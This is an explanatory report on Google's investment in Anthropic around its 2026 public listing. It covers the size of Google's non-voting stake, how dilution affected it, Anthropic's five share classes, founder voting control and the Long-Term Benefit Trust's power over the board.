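# Google's Investment in Anthropic and the Company's Independence and Safety Governance

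## What has Google invested in Anthropic, and what does it own?

Anthropic is an AI company based in San Francisco that develops and sells a family of models called Claude. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Anthropic says its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, has been one of its main investors since 2023.

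Google is also Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor. It designs an AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and rents Anthropic the chips and data-centre capacity (together called compute) used to train and run Claude. It sells Claude to its cloud customers and keeps a fee. It also sells its own Gemini models, which compete with Claude for many of the same buyers. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

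Anthropic filed a draft prospectus, the disclosure document for its sale of shares to the public, on October 26, 2026, and the final version on November 18, the day before its shares began trading on Nasdaq. Until then, outsiders had to piece together Google's position from court papers, press reports and Alphabet's accounts. The size of Google's stake and many of the investment's terms are now public. It is harder to tell whether the stake lets Google influence a company that says it puts safety ahead of profit, and the answer depends first on what Google bought.

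### Profits and votes

An ordinary share in a company entitles its owner to dividends, if the company pays any, and to the proceeds from selling the share. It also lets the owner vote on directors and certain large decisions, such as a merger. A company may also sell shares that carry no vote. If a company has 100 shares and one investor holds 14 without votes, that investor collects $14 of every $100 the company pays out to shareholders, but only the owners of the other 86 shares choose the directors.

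Google's stake consists of Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as the Class A stock sold to the public but no vote except where the law requires one. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of the prospectus, the holders of Class N stock are mainly "strategic business partners", and their shares generally become voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a buyer would therefore generally get voting rights that Google lacks, which is one reason to value Google's shares at the public price.

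Anthropic also differs from most companies in its legal form and in who appoints its directors. It is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, appointed a majority of its current directors.

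### From the first investment to the $40 billion commitment

Google first invested in Anthropic in early 2023, putting in about $300 million, according to press reports. That October it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, including $500 million immediately, and in January 2025 it added roughly another $1 billion.

Those sums bought a large share of Anthropic because its valuation was still low. Investors valued the company at $4 billion in May 2023 and $18.1 billion early in 2024, according to Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile by a vendor of private-company data. An investment of $1 billion buys a quarter of a company valued at $4 billion, including the new money. By May 2026 Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, and the same investment would have bought about a tenth of one percent.

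By early 2025 Google had invested about $3 billion and held about 14% of Anthropic. The percentage comes from court documents, as does the 15% contractual cap on Google's holding reported in Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Nolan describes the investment as straight equity, but Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) traces the stake partly to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. By the time of the listing the difference no longer mattered much for ownership, since converted notes are shares.

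Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that on April 24, 2026, Google committed $10 billion in cash immediately and a further $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The targets concern revenue, and Anthropic redacted them from the contracts it later filed, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Google was also to supply Anthropic with five gigawatts of computing capacity under the deal. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* noted that Amazon had announced a similar deal a few days earlier, with $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

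Google invested its $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion. Some accounts of the deal, including one by the financial news site Caproasia, instead describe Anthropic as a $380 billion company. Both figures come from a funding round that closed in February. Investors in that round valued Anthropic at $350 billion before their investment (the "pre-money" valuation), and the $30 billion in cash they put in raised its value to $380 billion (the "post-money" valuation). GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor that led the round, gave the higher figure in its announcement. Both valuations imply the same price per share.

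Google therefore seems to have bought in April at February's price. Amazon's accounts support this reading, because they record its own $5 billion purchase that spring as Series G stock, the class Anthropic created for the February round, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). At the end of May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported. That valued the existing company at $900 billion, more than twice the valuation at which Google had bought five weeks before.

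### Where the $40 billion went

By Lichtenberg's count, Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic just before the listing. Roughly $3 billion of that came in earlier years and $10 billion in April, so Google must have invested about $10 billion more between April and the listing.

Google probably put $10 billion into Anthropic's May round. According to GIC (2026), the round's $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Amazon supplied $5 billion of that, and GIC does not attribute the other $10 billion. Amazon's $5 billion came out of the $20 billion it had held back in April, leaving $15 billion available. If Google's $10 billion likewise came out of its $30 billion, $20 billion should have remained. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, gives the same figure for the amount still on offer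 just before the listing.

Under a March 2026 agreement, Google could buy up to $10 billion more in Anthropic stock, as Class N shares, at the price the public paid in the listing. Anything it spent this way would reduce, dollar for dollar, the financing that Anthropic could still call on (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use*, 2026). As of November 10 there was no sign that Google had used the option, but a week later the draft prospectus listed it as a buyer.

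On November 18 Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share. Two days later Anthropic (2026) reported that it had closed the offering and had also sold 313,253,007 Class N shares privately at the same price, for about $26.0 billion. The private buyers were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each.

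| When | Google's payment | Running total | Left of the $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | about $3 billion | $3 billion | |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | $13 billion | $30 billion |
| May 2026 (probable date) | $10 billion | $23 billion | $20 billion |
| November 2026 | about $10 billion | $33 billion | $10 billion |

Google had therefore paid about three quarters of the April commitment within seven months. The November purchase was part of the $40 billion, not an addition to it. But as Zinner points out, the purchase gave Anthropic the cash at closing, so it no longer had to meet the conditions for drawing the money later.

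Google was a large contributor throughout but never the main one. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its draft prospectus and had $131 billion of it on hand. Google's $23 billion was about a sixth of the total. Its $10 billion in November was about a twelfth of the $119.5 billion that investors paid in the public and private sales together. The $10 billion that Google has still to provide is modest compared with these totals.

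### What the stake is worth

After the listing, Google held about 1.77 billion shares. They were worth about $147 billion at $83 each and made up 13.4% of Anthropic's stock, according to Lichtenberg's account of the final prospectus. Google had paid about $33 billion for them, an average of less than $19 a share, so its paper gain was about $114 billion. At $83 a share, the $10 billion November purchase would have added only about 120 million shares, less than 1% of the company.

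Many reports give Google's stake as 13.7%. That figure comes from the draft of November 17, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) summarised. The draft assumed a price of $74, at which Google's $10 billion would have bought 135,135,135 shares. The higher final price cut this by almost 15 million. Anthropic also enlarged the public offering from 825 million shares to 980 million by issuing new shares. These changes account for nearly all of the difference. After the final prospectus, the banks that managed the sale used their right to buy another 147 million new shares, which reduced Google's stake slightly further, to a little under 13.3%.

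If 13.4% of Anthropic is worth $147 billion, the whole company should be worth about $1.1 trillion, yet Lichtenberg cites a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the same $83 share price. The percentage probably counts only existing shares, while the valuation also counts shares that Anthropic has promised to issue, for instance to employees and holders of convertible notes. Including those, there are about 18 billion shares, and Google's portion is just under 10%. The 13.4% describes Google's stake at the listing, and the 10% is closer to what Google would hold if Anthropic issued all the promised shares and Google bought no more.

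### Why the percentage hardly moved

Google's total investment grew from about $3 billion to about $33 billion between early 2025 and November 2026, but its share of the company fell from about 14% to 13.4% because of dilution. When a company raises money, it usually creates and sells new shares, so existing shareholders who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage of the company.

Dividing the new money in a round by the valuation that includes it gives an estimate of how much the round diluted earlier holders. In February 2026, new investors paid $30 billion into a company worth $380 billion afterwards, so they received 7.9% of it, and each earlier holder's percentage fell by 7.9% of its previous level. The table applies this rule to an investor who held 14% after the March 2025 funding round and bought no more shares. The September 2025 figures come from Anthropic's announcement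 of that round.

| Round | New money | Valuation afterwards | Portion sold | What is left of the 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| April 2026 (Google and Amazon) | $15 billion | $395 billion | 3.8% | 11.5% |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| November 2026 listing | 1.27 billion new shares | 13.2 billion shares | 9.6% | 9.7% |

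The passive investor ends with a little under 10%. Google bought more shares, and the same method can estimate how much each purchase added. The $10 billion it invested in April bought about 2.5% of Anthropic, which later rounds diluted to 2.1%. The $10 billion that probably came in May bought about 1%, and the November purchase about 0.9%. Together these purchases add about four percentage points, bringing the total to a little under 14%, close to the 13.4% in the prospectus. The estimate is rough because it leaves out shares issued to employees and mixes valuations that count promised shares with a final percentage that does not. Even fairly large corrections would not change the main result, which is that roughly seven tenths of Google's stake comes from its first $3 billion, and the $30 billion it paid in 2026 did little more than replace what it had lost to dilution.

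Despite its size, the $40 billion commitment announced in April kept Google's ownership stake in Anthropic about where it had been, and the contractual ceiling left little room for an increase.

### Amazon's stake

Amazon is the natural comparison because it also supplies Anthropic with chips, resells Claude and sells its own models. After the listing, it held 1.94 billion Class N shares, the same class as Google's, or 14.6%, worth about $161 billion. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, little more than half of Google's total. It put $8 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and made two purchases of $5 billion each in the spring of 2026.

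Amazon has more stock for less money because of those notes. According to Technopolis News, they convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. The public paid $83. Amazon has converted only some of the notes. If it converted the rest, it would hold about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, and the additional shares would have been worth roughly $128 billion at the listing price. Amazon's economic interest is therefore potentially about twice the size of Google's, although the two stakes look alike in the ownership table.

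For now, a contract lets Amazon's notes convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, and Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the listing. Amazon has 14.6%, but the contract presumably measures ownership against a wider count of shares, on which its existing holding is about 11%. Google's purchase agreement provided for a smaller share purchase, with a note to cover the remainder, if the full amount would have carried it over an ownership threshold. Subtracting Google's 13.4% stake from its 15% ceiling shows how close it is to the ceiling only if the ceiling uses the same share count as the prospectus.

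### How an investor can influence a company

Google's stake, worth $147 billion, gives it a strong interest in how Anthropic fares. Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private holding, so a fall in Anthropic's value would show in Alphabet's results. That interest does not by itself give Google influence over Anthropic. An investor can influence a company in five main ways, only two of which depend on the kind of shares it owns.

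Anthropic's Class A stock and a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders generally carry the vote on matters put to shareholders. Google holds Class N stock, which does not carry that vote.

An investor can have a seat on the board or the right to name a director. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the company's largest decisions. Investors in young companies often negotiate for a seat when they invest, whatever the size of their holding.

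A company can write conditions into a contract without owning shares in the other party. A lender may refuse further money if the borrower misses a target, and a landlord may take back the premises if the rent is late. Zinner observes that Anthropic's suppliers hold such contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent. He correctly adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

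Google can learn things that other shareholders do not know, because an investor that also hosts a company's computers and processes its sales may see that company's prices, customer demand and growth plans. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies could use such knowledge in their own competing businesses.

Finally, the company may depend on the investor, which can happen without a clause in any agreement. Managers who expect to need a supplier's chips next year have a reason to avoid offending it now, even if the supplier has asked for nothing, and an outsider would find it hard to detect that they had done so. Google's investment of about $33 billion is much less than what Anthropic has committed to pay Google for compute, which is at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, whether or not Anthropic uses the compute.

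## Can Google vote or choose Anthropic's directors?

Google cannot vote for Anthropic's directors. Two other shareholders, the Trust and a company owned by the co-founders, can together fill every board seat. Google's Class N stock carries a vote only where Delaware law requires one, and Google could use that vote to protect the terms of its shares but not to direct the company.

Google had accepted similar terms well before the listing. In March 2025, the press, citing court filings, reported that Google had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

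Until the listing, other investors who held voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026). Preferred stock is the kind that investors in private companies usually buy, and it often comes with extra rights. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, its basic legal document, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. Google had no votes, so it had no part in choosing that director.

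### The five classes of stock

Class A and Class N stock carry economic rights. The other three classes exist only to distribute votes. The table combines the descriptions in the draft prospectus with details from Rijo and from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion or expiry |
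|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Does not convert |
| N | Google, Amazon, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days |
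| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None | Holders lose it if they join a competitor |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of three directors. The Class F share always has 50.1% of this vote, however many Class A shares exist, so selling stock to the public cannot dilute the founders' majority. If there are 9 billion Class A votes, the Class F share counts for about 9.04 billion. If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, that number rises to about 10.04 billion.

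The seven co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together. Google owns 1.77 billion, so its economic interest in Anthropic is only slightly larger than theirs. If the founders all vote the same way, their Class A shares add about nine percentage points to the 50.1%. Chief executive Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements that Rijo found among the exhibits to the draft prospectus.

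Google has no claim to Class E stock, which gives employees a vote on a few questions. While Anthropic was still planning the stock, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

### When Class N stock can vote

If Google sold 100 million of its non-voting Class N shares to a pension fund, the fund would get 100 million votes. The shares would stay non-voting if Google moved them to another Alphabet subsidiary, so Google cannot get votes for itself this way.

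The legal exception is in Section 242(b)(2) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its powers, preferences or special rights, even if the charter calls the shares non-voting. The amendment fails unless the holders of a majority of that class approve it. If Anthropic proposed to halve the dividends on Class N stock and leave Class A alone, the Class N holders could block the change. They could probably also block an amendment that took away their right to convert on a sale.

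Google could not stop an amendment alone. The known Class N holdings come to about 4.75 billion shares: Amazon's 1.94 billion, Google's 1.77 billion, 847 million in the Public Benefit Fund and about 193 million that the other suppliers bought privately at the listing. Google has about 37% of that total and Amazon about 41%. Together they could stop an amendment, and either could do so with enough support from other holders. If Nvidia or Microsoft has older Class N holdings, both percentages would be somewhat lower. Amazon could reach a majority of the class alone if it converted all its notes into Class N stock.

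The Delaware Supreme Court read the rule narrowly in a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, which both have non-voting shares and had amended their charters to shield executives from some lawsuits. Holders of the non-voting shares argued that the amendments took away their power to sue. The court held that the rule covers only the rights a charter attaches to a particular class, and that the power to sue belongs to all shareholders. On that reading, a change to Anthropic's public benefit purpose would probably not trigger a Class N vote. Delaware law also does not give non-voting stock a vote on an ordinary merger.

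### Who elects the seven directors

The general vote elects three directors and the Trust elects four. The Class F share carries more than half of the general vote, so its holder decides all three of those seats even if every other shareholder is opposed.

According to Zinner, filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. An approval right normally lets its holder reject a candidate but not install one. If the holder kept refusing, the seat would stay empty, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by the general vote. Google is unlikely to hold this right. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the draft prospectus describes the Trust and Founder LLC as collectively able to elect every director, which leaves little room for an outside investor's veto.

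The table shows the board as loops described it on October 7, 2026, under the charter in force before the listing.

| Director | Background | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder, chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital | Voting preferred shareholders |
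| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The Trust, by inference |
| Vacant | | The Trust |

Anthropic did not announce who chose Liddell, but loops reasons that only a Trust seat was open. The three seats in the table's top rows match the three that the general vote now fills, so Razavi would need the founders' support to be re-elected. No director in the table is a Google executive or held a seat that Google could fill.

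The vacancy began in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. It left the Trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats in October, although the Trust had the right to a majority. The pre-listing charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, so the empty Trust seat gave management an advantage in a divided vote.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that two of the Trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Hastings was the lead independent director. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee. Most Nasdaq-listed companies must fill that committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules.

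### If Google's shares carried votes

Google would still elect no one if its stock were Class A. Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the listing. If Google's became voting shares and Amazon's stayed as they are, about 11.3 billion would carry votes, and Google would own 15.7% of them. All Class A stock together has 49.9% of the general vote, so Google would have:

15.7% × 49.9% = 7.8%

This calculation assumes everyone except Amazon holds Class A shares and leaves out the extra shares the banks bought after the final prospectus. Removing the Public Benefit Fund and the other suppliers' November purchases from the voting shares raises Google's portion to about 8.6%. Either way, Founder LLC's 50.1% would decide the three general seats, and the Trust would fill the rest.

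Google's votes would count for more if the founders disagreed. When a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Google's 16% or 17% of the Class A stock would then carry 16% or 17% of the general vote. That could decide a close election, but only for the three seats outside the Trust's control.

A single unaffiliated investor that bought Google's whole stake would get roughly 8% of the general vote. Choosing that buyer is the closest Google can come to influencing Anthropic's elections through its shares.

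### When the founders' share lapses

The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in Founder LLC has stayed below three of the original seven for 90 days. Some reports add that the remaining founders must keep a minimum stake. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say in the controlling vote, which implies a minimum of about 2%. For a founder who started with 240 million shares, that would be 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the listing price. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would leave them with 20%, far above that minimum.

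After a lapse, the Class A holders would have the entire general vote, and Google would still have none of it. But a buyer of Google's stake would hold about 16% or 17% of that vote instead of 8%, so Google's choice of buyer would matter more.

According to KSL, the board would also be split into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. Companies once commonly used staggered boards like this to slow hostile takeovers, because a new owner has to wait through more than one election to replace most of the directors. Most large American companies now elect all their directors annually. Anthropic's plan would make it harder for an investor that had bought a large block of votes to take over the general seats quickly. The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board has no expiry date.

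### Limits on how much Google can own

The share class definitions don't stop Google from buying Class A stock on Nasdaq, so any restriction would have to come from a contract. If the 15% ceiling that Nolan reported still applies, Google couldn't buy enough to elect a director. If the ceiling is based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, Google could add about 210 million shares, which would give it around 1% of the general vote. If it also counts shares that Anthropic has promised to issue, for a total of 18 billion, Google could add about 930 million and reach around 5%.

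Amazon can waive the 12% limit on converting its notes, so the limit does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon. The limit may serve Amazon's own purposes, such as accounting or regulation, but the reported terms don't show which.

According to EconoTimes, the ownership threshold in Google's November purchase agreement limited Google's shareholding but not how much financing it could provide, because a note would have covered any amount it could not take in shares.

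These caps limit Google's economic stake more than its power, because Class N stock would generally have no vote whether Google held 20% or 30%. They would matter more if Google persuaded Anthropic to exchange that stock for Class A.

### Rights that Google might hold by contract

An investor can use a contract, usually an investors' rights agreement, to obtain rights that its shares do not carry. Anthropic filed one of these agreements with its draft prospectus, along with financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom.

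Such agreements commonly give investors information, consent and registration rights. Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts and budgets, and they often end when a company lists its shares and starts reporting publicly. Of the three, only consent rights let an investor block specified actions, such as a sale of the company. Registration rights require the company to do the paperwork that lets an investor sell privately bought shares to the public. They would help Google sell its stake in Anthropic, and because Google's shares turn into voting stock when it sells them, they would also help it transfer votes to the buyers.

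The publicly known terms of Google's contracts concern money. They include the revenue targets for its later payments, the option to buy shares at the listing price and the ownership threshold. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. According to Rijo, the securities rule it relied on allows a company to withhold only terms that it treats as both confidential and immaterial, meaning unimportant to investors. A right for Google to veto a model release or a change in safety policy would be very hard to describe as immaterial, so the redacted parts probably don't contain one. However, a revenue target can affect a company's decisions without giving anyone a veto.

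### Microsoft's non-voting shares in Apple

Lichtenberg compares Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic with Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple. Apple was short of money, and Microsoft, its main competitor in operating systems, helped it survive by buying $150 million of non-voting preferred stock.

Microsoft's terms for its investment in Apple were better than Google's for Anthropic in one respect. After three years, Microsoft could convert its preferred stock into ordinary voting shares, and it did so in 2000 and 2001. Google has to sell its Class N shares before they gain a vote.

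The Apple deal also shows how an investor can get what it wants without voting. Alongside the share purchase, Microsoft agreed to keep producing Office for Apple's computers for five years, and Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer their default browser. A US court found in 1999 that Microsoft had pressured Apple to favour its browser by threatening to cancel Office for the Mac. Microsoft had this leverage without votes because Apple needed Office. For Anthropic, the closest equivalent to Office is the supply of Google's chips.

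### Founder control in place of investor control

Critics object that Anthropic has kept power from investors by giving it to its founders. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Founder LLC decides by majority, so any four of its seven members can control the general vote. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Popular AI accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that a small group's judgments about safety and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. Public shareholders cannot remove the founders if those judgments turn out badly.

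Anthropic says its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that without extra votes the founders would have had a limited voice after the listing. The company is concerned that shareholders who want higher profits could press it to give up the public benefit it was set up to pursue.

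Other technology founders have made similar arrangements. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This is some reassurance for investors, but it does not show whether founders make better safety decisions than shareholders would.

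Class N stock already keeps Google from voting, so Anthropic did not need the Class F share for that. It protects the founders mainly from public shareholders and anyone who later buys a large block of Class A stock, including a buyer of Google's stake. Even without the Class F share, outside shareholders could elect only three of the seven directors.

Founder control changes whom Google would have to persuade. In a company with dispersed voting shares, other large investors might oppose a decision that a supplier wanted. At Anthropic, four founders can decide the general vote, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company, which depends on Google for compute. If the founders favored a concession to Google, the other shareholders could not outvote them, and the Trust's directors would be the main check inside the company.

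## What can the Long-Term Benefit Trust do, and who can overrule it?

The Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors but cannot tell them what to do, and the founders and employees together can overrule it. Google's Class N shares give Google no say in overruling the Trust. Anthropic kept the Trust's rules private for three years, and critics suspected that large investors, perhaps including Google, could abolish the Trust.

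### How the Trust works

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which the company turned into the Trust in 2023. In a statement explaining the change, Anthropic argued that directors have strong incentives to put shareholders' financial interests first, because shareholders elect them and can remove or sue them. Public benefit corporation status lets directors weigh other interests but does not make them answerable to anyone else. Anthropic therefore created a shareholder with no money at stake and gave it the right to elect directors. It expected the Trust to stay out of daily business and concentrate on rare, extreme risks, for example by giving managers reason to test new models for catastrophic dangers before racing to release them.

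Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the Trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company chose an unusual legal form, a Delaware "purpose trust", which serves an aim rather than particular people. It therefore has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees for mismanaging its property, as an ordinary trust does. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects, so they are not free to ignore profit.

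The trustees serve renewable one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and the trustees have since elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their task. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit.

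Anthropic must also warn the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops, who read the charter in force just before the listing. An earlier charter required five calendar days' warning before a transfer of half the voting power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. The 2023 accounts mention only a right to notice, so the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors within the warning period to stop anything.

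### From one director to a majority

Under the 2023 plan, the Trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The charter allowed the Trust to elect the third director on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By May 2024, the company expected this to happen in November 2024.

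By then, Google and Amazon had promised Anthropic billions of dollars. If their payments counted toward the $6 billion, as seems likely, the two companies helped bring the Trust's majority forward by two and a half years.

The Trust was slow to use its right to appoint directors. It appointed its first, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Reed Hastings followed in 2025, Chris Liddell (by loops's inference) in February 2026 and Vas Narasimhan on April 14, 2026. Anthropic then announced that the Trust's appointees made up a majority of the board. That majority ended when Kreps resigned on May 22. The Trust had been entitled to a majority since November 2024, but as of early October 2026 its appointees had held one for only 38 days.

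The Trust's power over the board depends on the trustees filling the board seats they control, and they often left one open. Finding directors for such a company takes time, and nothing suggests that Google or any other investor caused the delay.

### The trustees

The Trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. Jason Matheny left after about three months to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he ran. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees had not replaced either of them by the end of May 2024.

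| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | By August 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 | By August 2026 |
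| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | |

Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as independent when it announced Cuéllar's appointment in January. Kahn (2026) reports that Cuéllar left seven months later to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October, leaving one seat open.

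Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, but Cuéllar's move shows that they can later work for it. A trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with the company's managers. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar, but a waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove the doubt.

Mowshowitz concludes from the draft prospectus that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The table mostly supports him. None of the four current trustees has spent their career on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as Christiano had, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The directors the Trust has chosen come from software, entertainment, government and medicine. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy,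 left the board when Kreps joined.

The defence of the Trust is that its job does not require technical researchers. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees do this mainly by choosing and advising directors, while Anthropic's staff test the models. Several trustees also have experience of large risks. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. He also recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Fontaine works on national security. Lichtenberg notes that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology.

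This defence works better for some of the Trust's duties than for others. A former central banker can recognise a conflict of interest in a supply contract, so the current trustees seem reasonably equipped to notice if Anthropic were favouring Google. They would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic's tests of a dangerous model were good enough, and would have to rely on the company's researchers or outside advisers. They could fill the vacant seat with someone who can judge the tests directly.

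The trustees have said little in public about how they use their powers. Anthropic's first annual Public Benefit Report (2026), a review of the company's progress toward its mission, ends with a commentary by the trustees. A regular commentary could become a useful record if the trustees used it to report disagreements with management.

### Electing a director and directing one

Directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgment, so a shareholder cannot give orders to a director it elects. Popular AI points out that the draft prospectus expressly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

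The Trust also has less control over one of its four seats than over the other three. Anthropic wrote in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public draft of the prospectus, that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Ortutay (2026) explains the exception in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The Trust elects three directors outright and nominates a fourth, but it can neither appoint nor remove the fourth without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay expects the founders to control that committee. Google has no part in this approval.

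If the founders and the trustees disagreed, each side could count on three seats. A sitting seventh director would stay until both sides agreed on a change. If the seventh seat were empty, the board could split evenly.

Suppose the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a model without adequate testing. They could ask for the test results, advise managers to wait and try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace the three directors they control, but the new directors would still need a fourth vote to stop the release. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, likewise says that the trustees cannot settle everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

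The threat of removal still matters, because directors who want to keep their seats will listen to the people who can remove them. The threat works best on large questions that develop over months. A supplier's informal pressure on managers would be harder for the Trust to counter. If Google hinted that chips would arrive sooner if Anthropic made some concession, the trustees might never hear of it unless a manager told them or they already knew what to ask.

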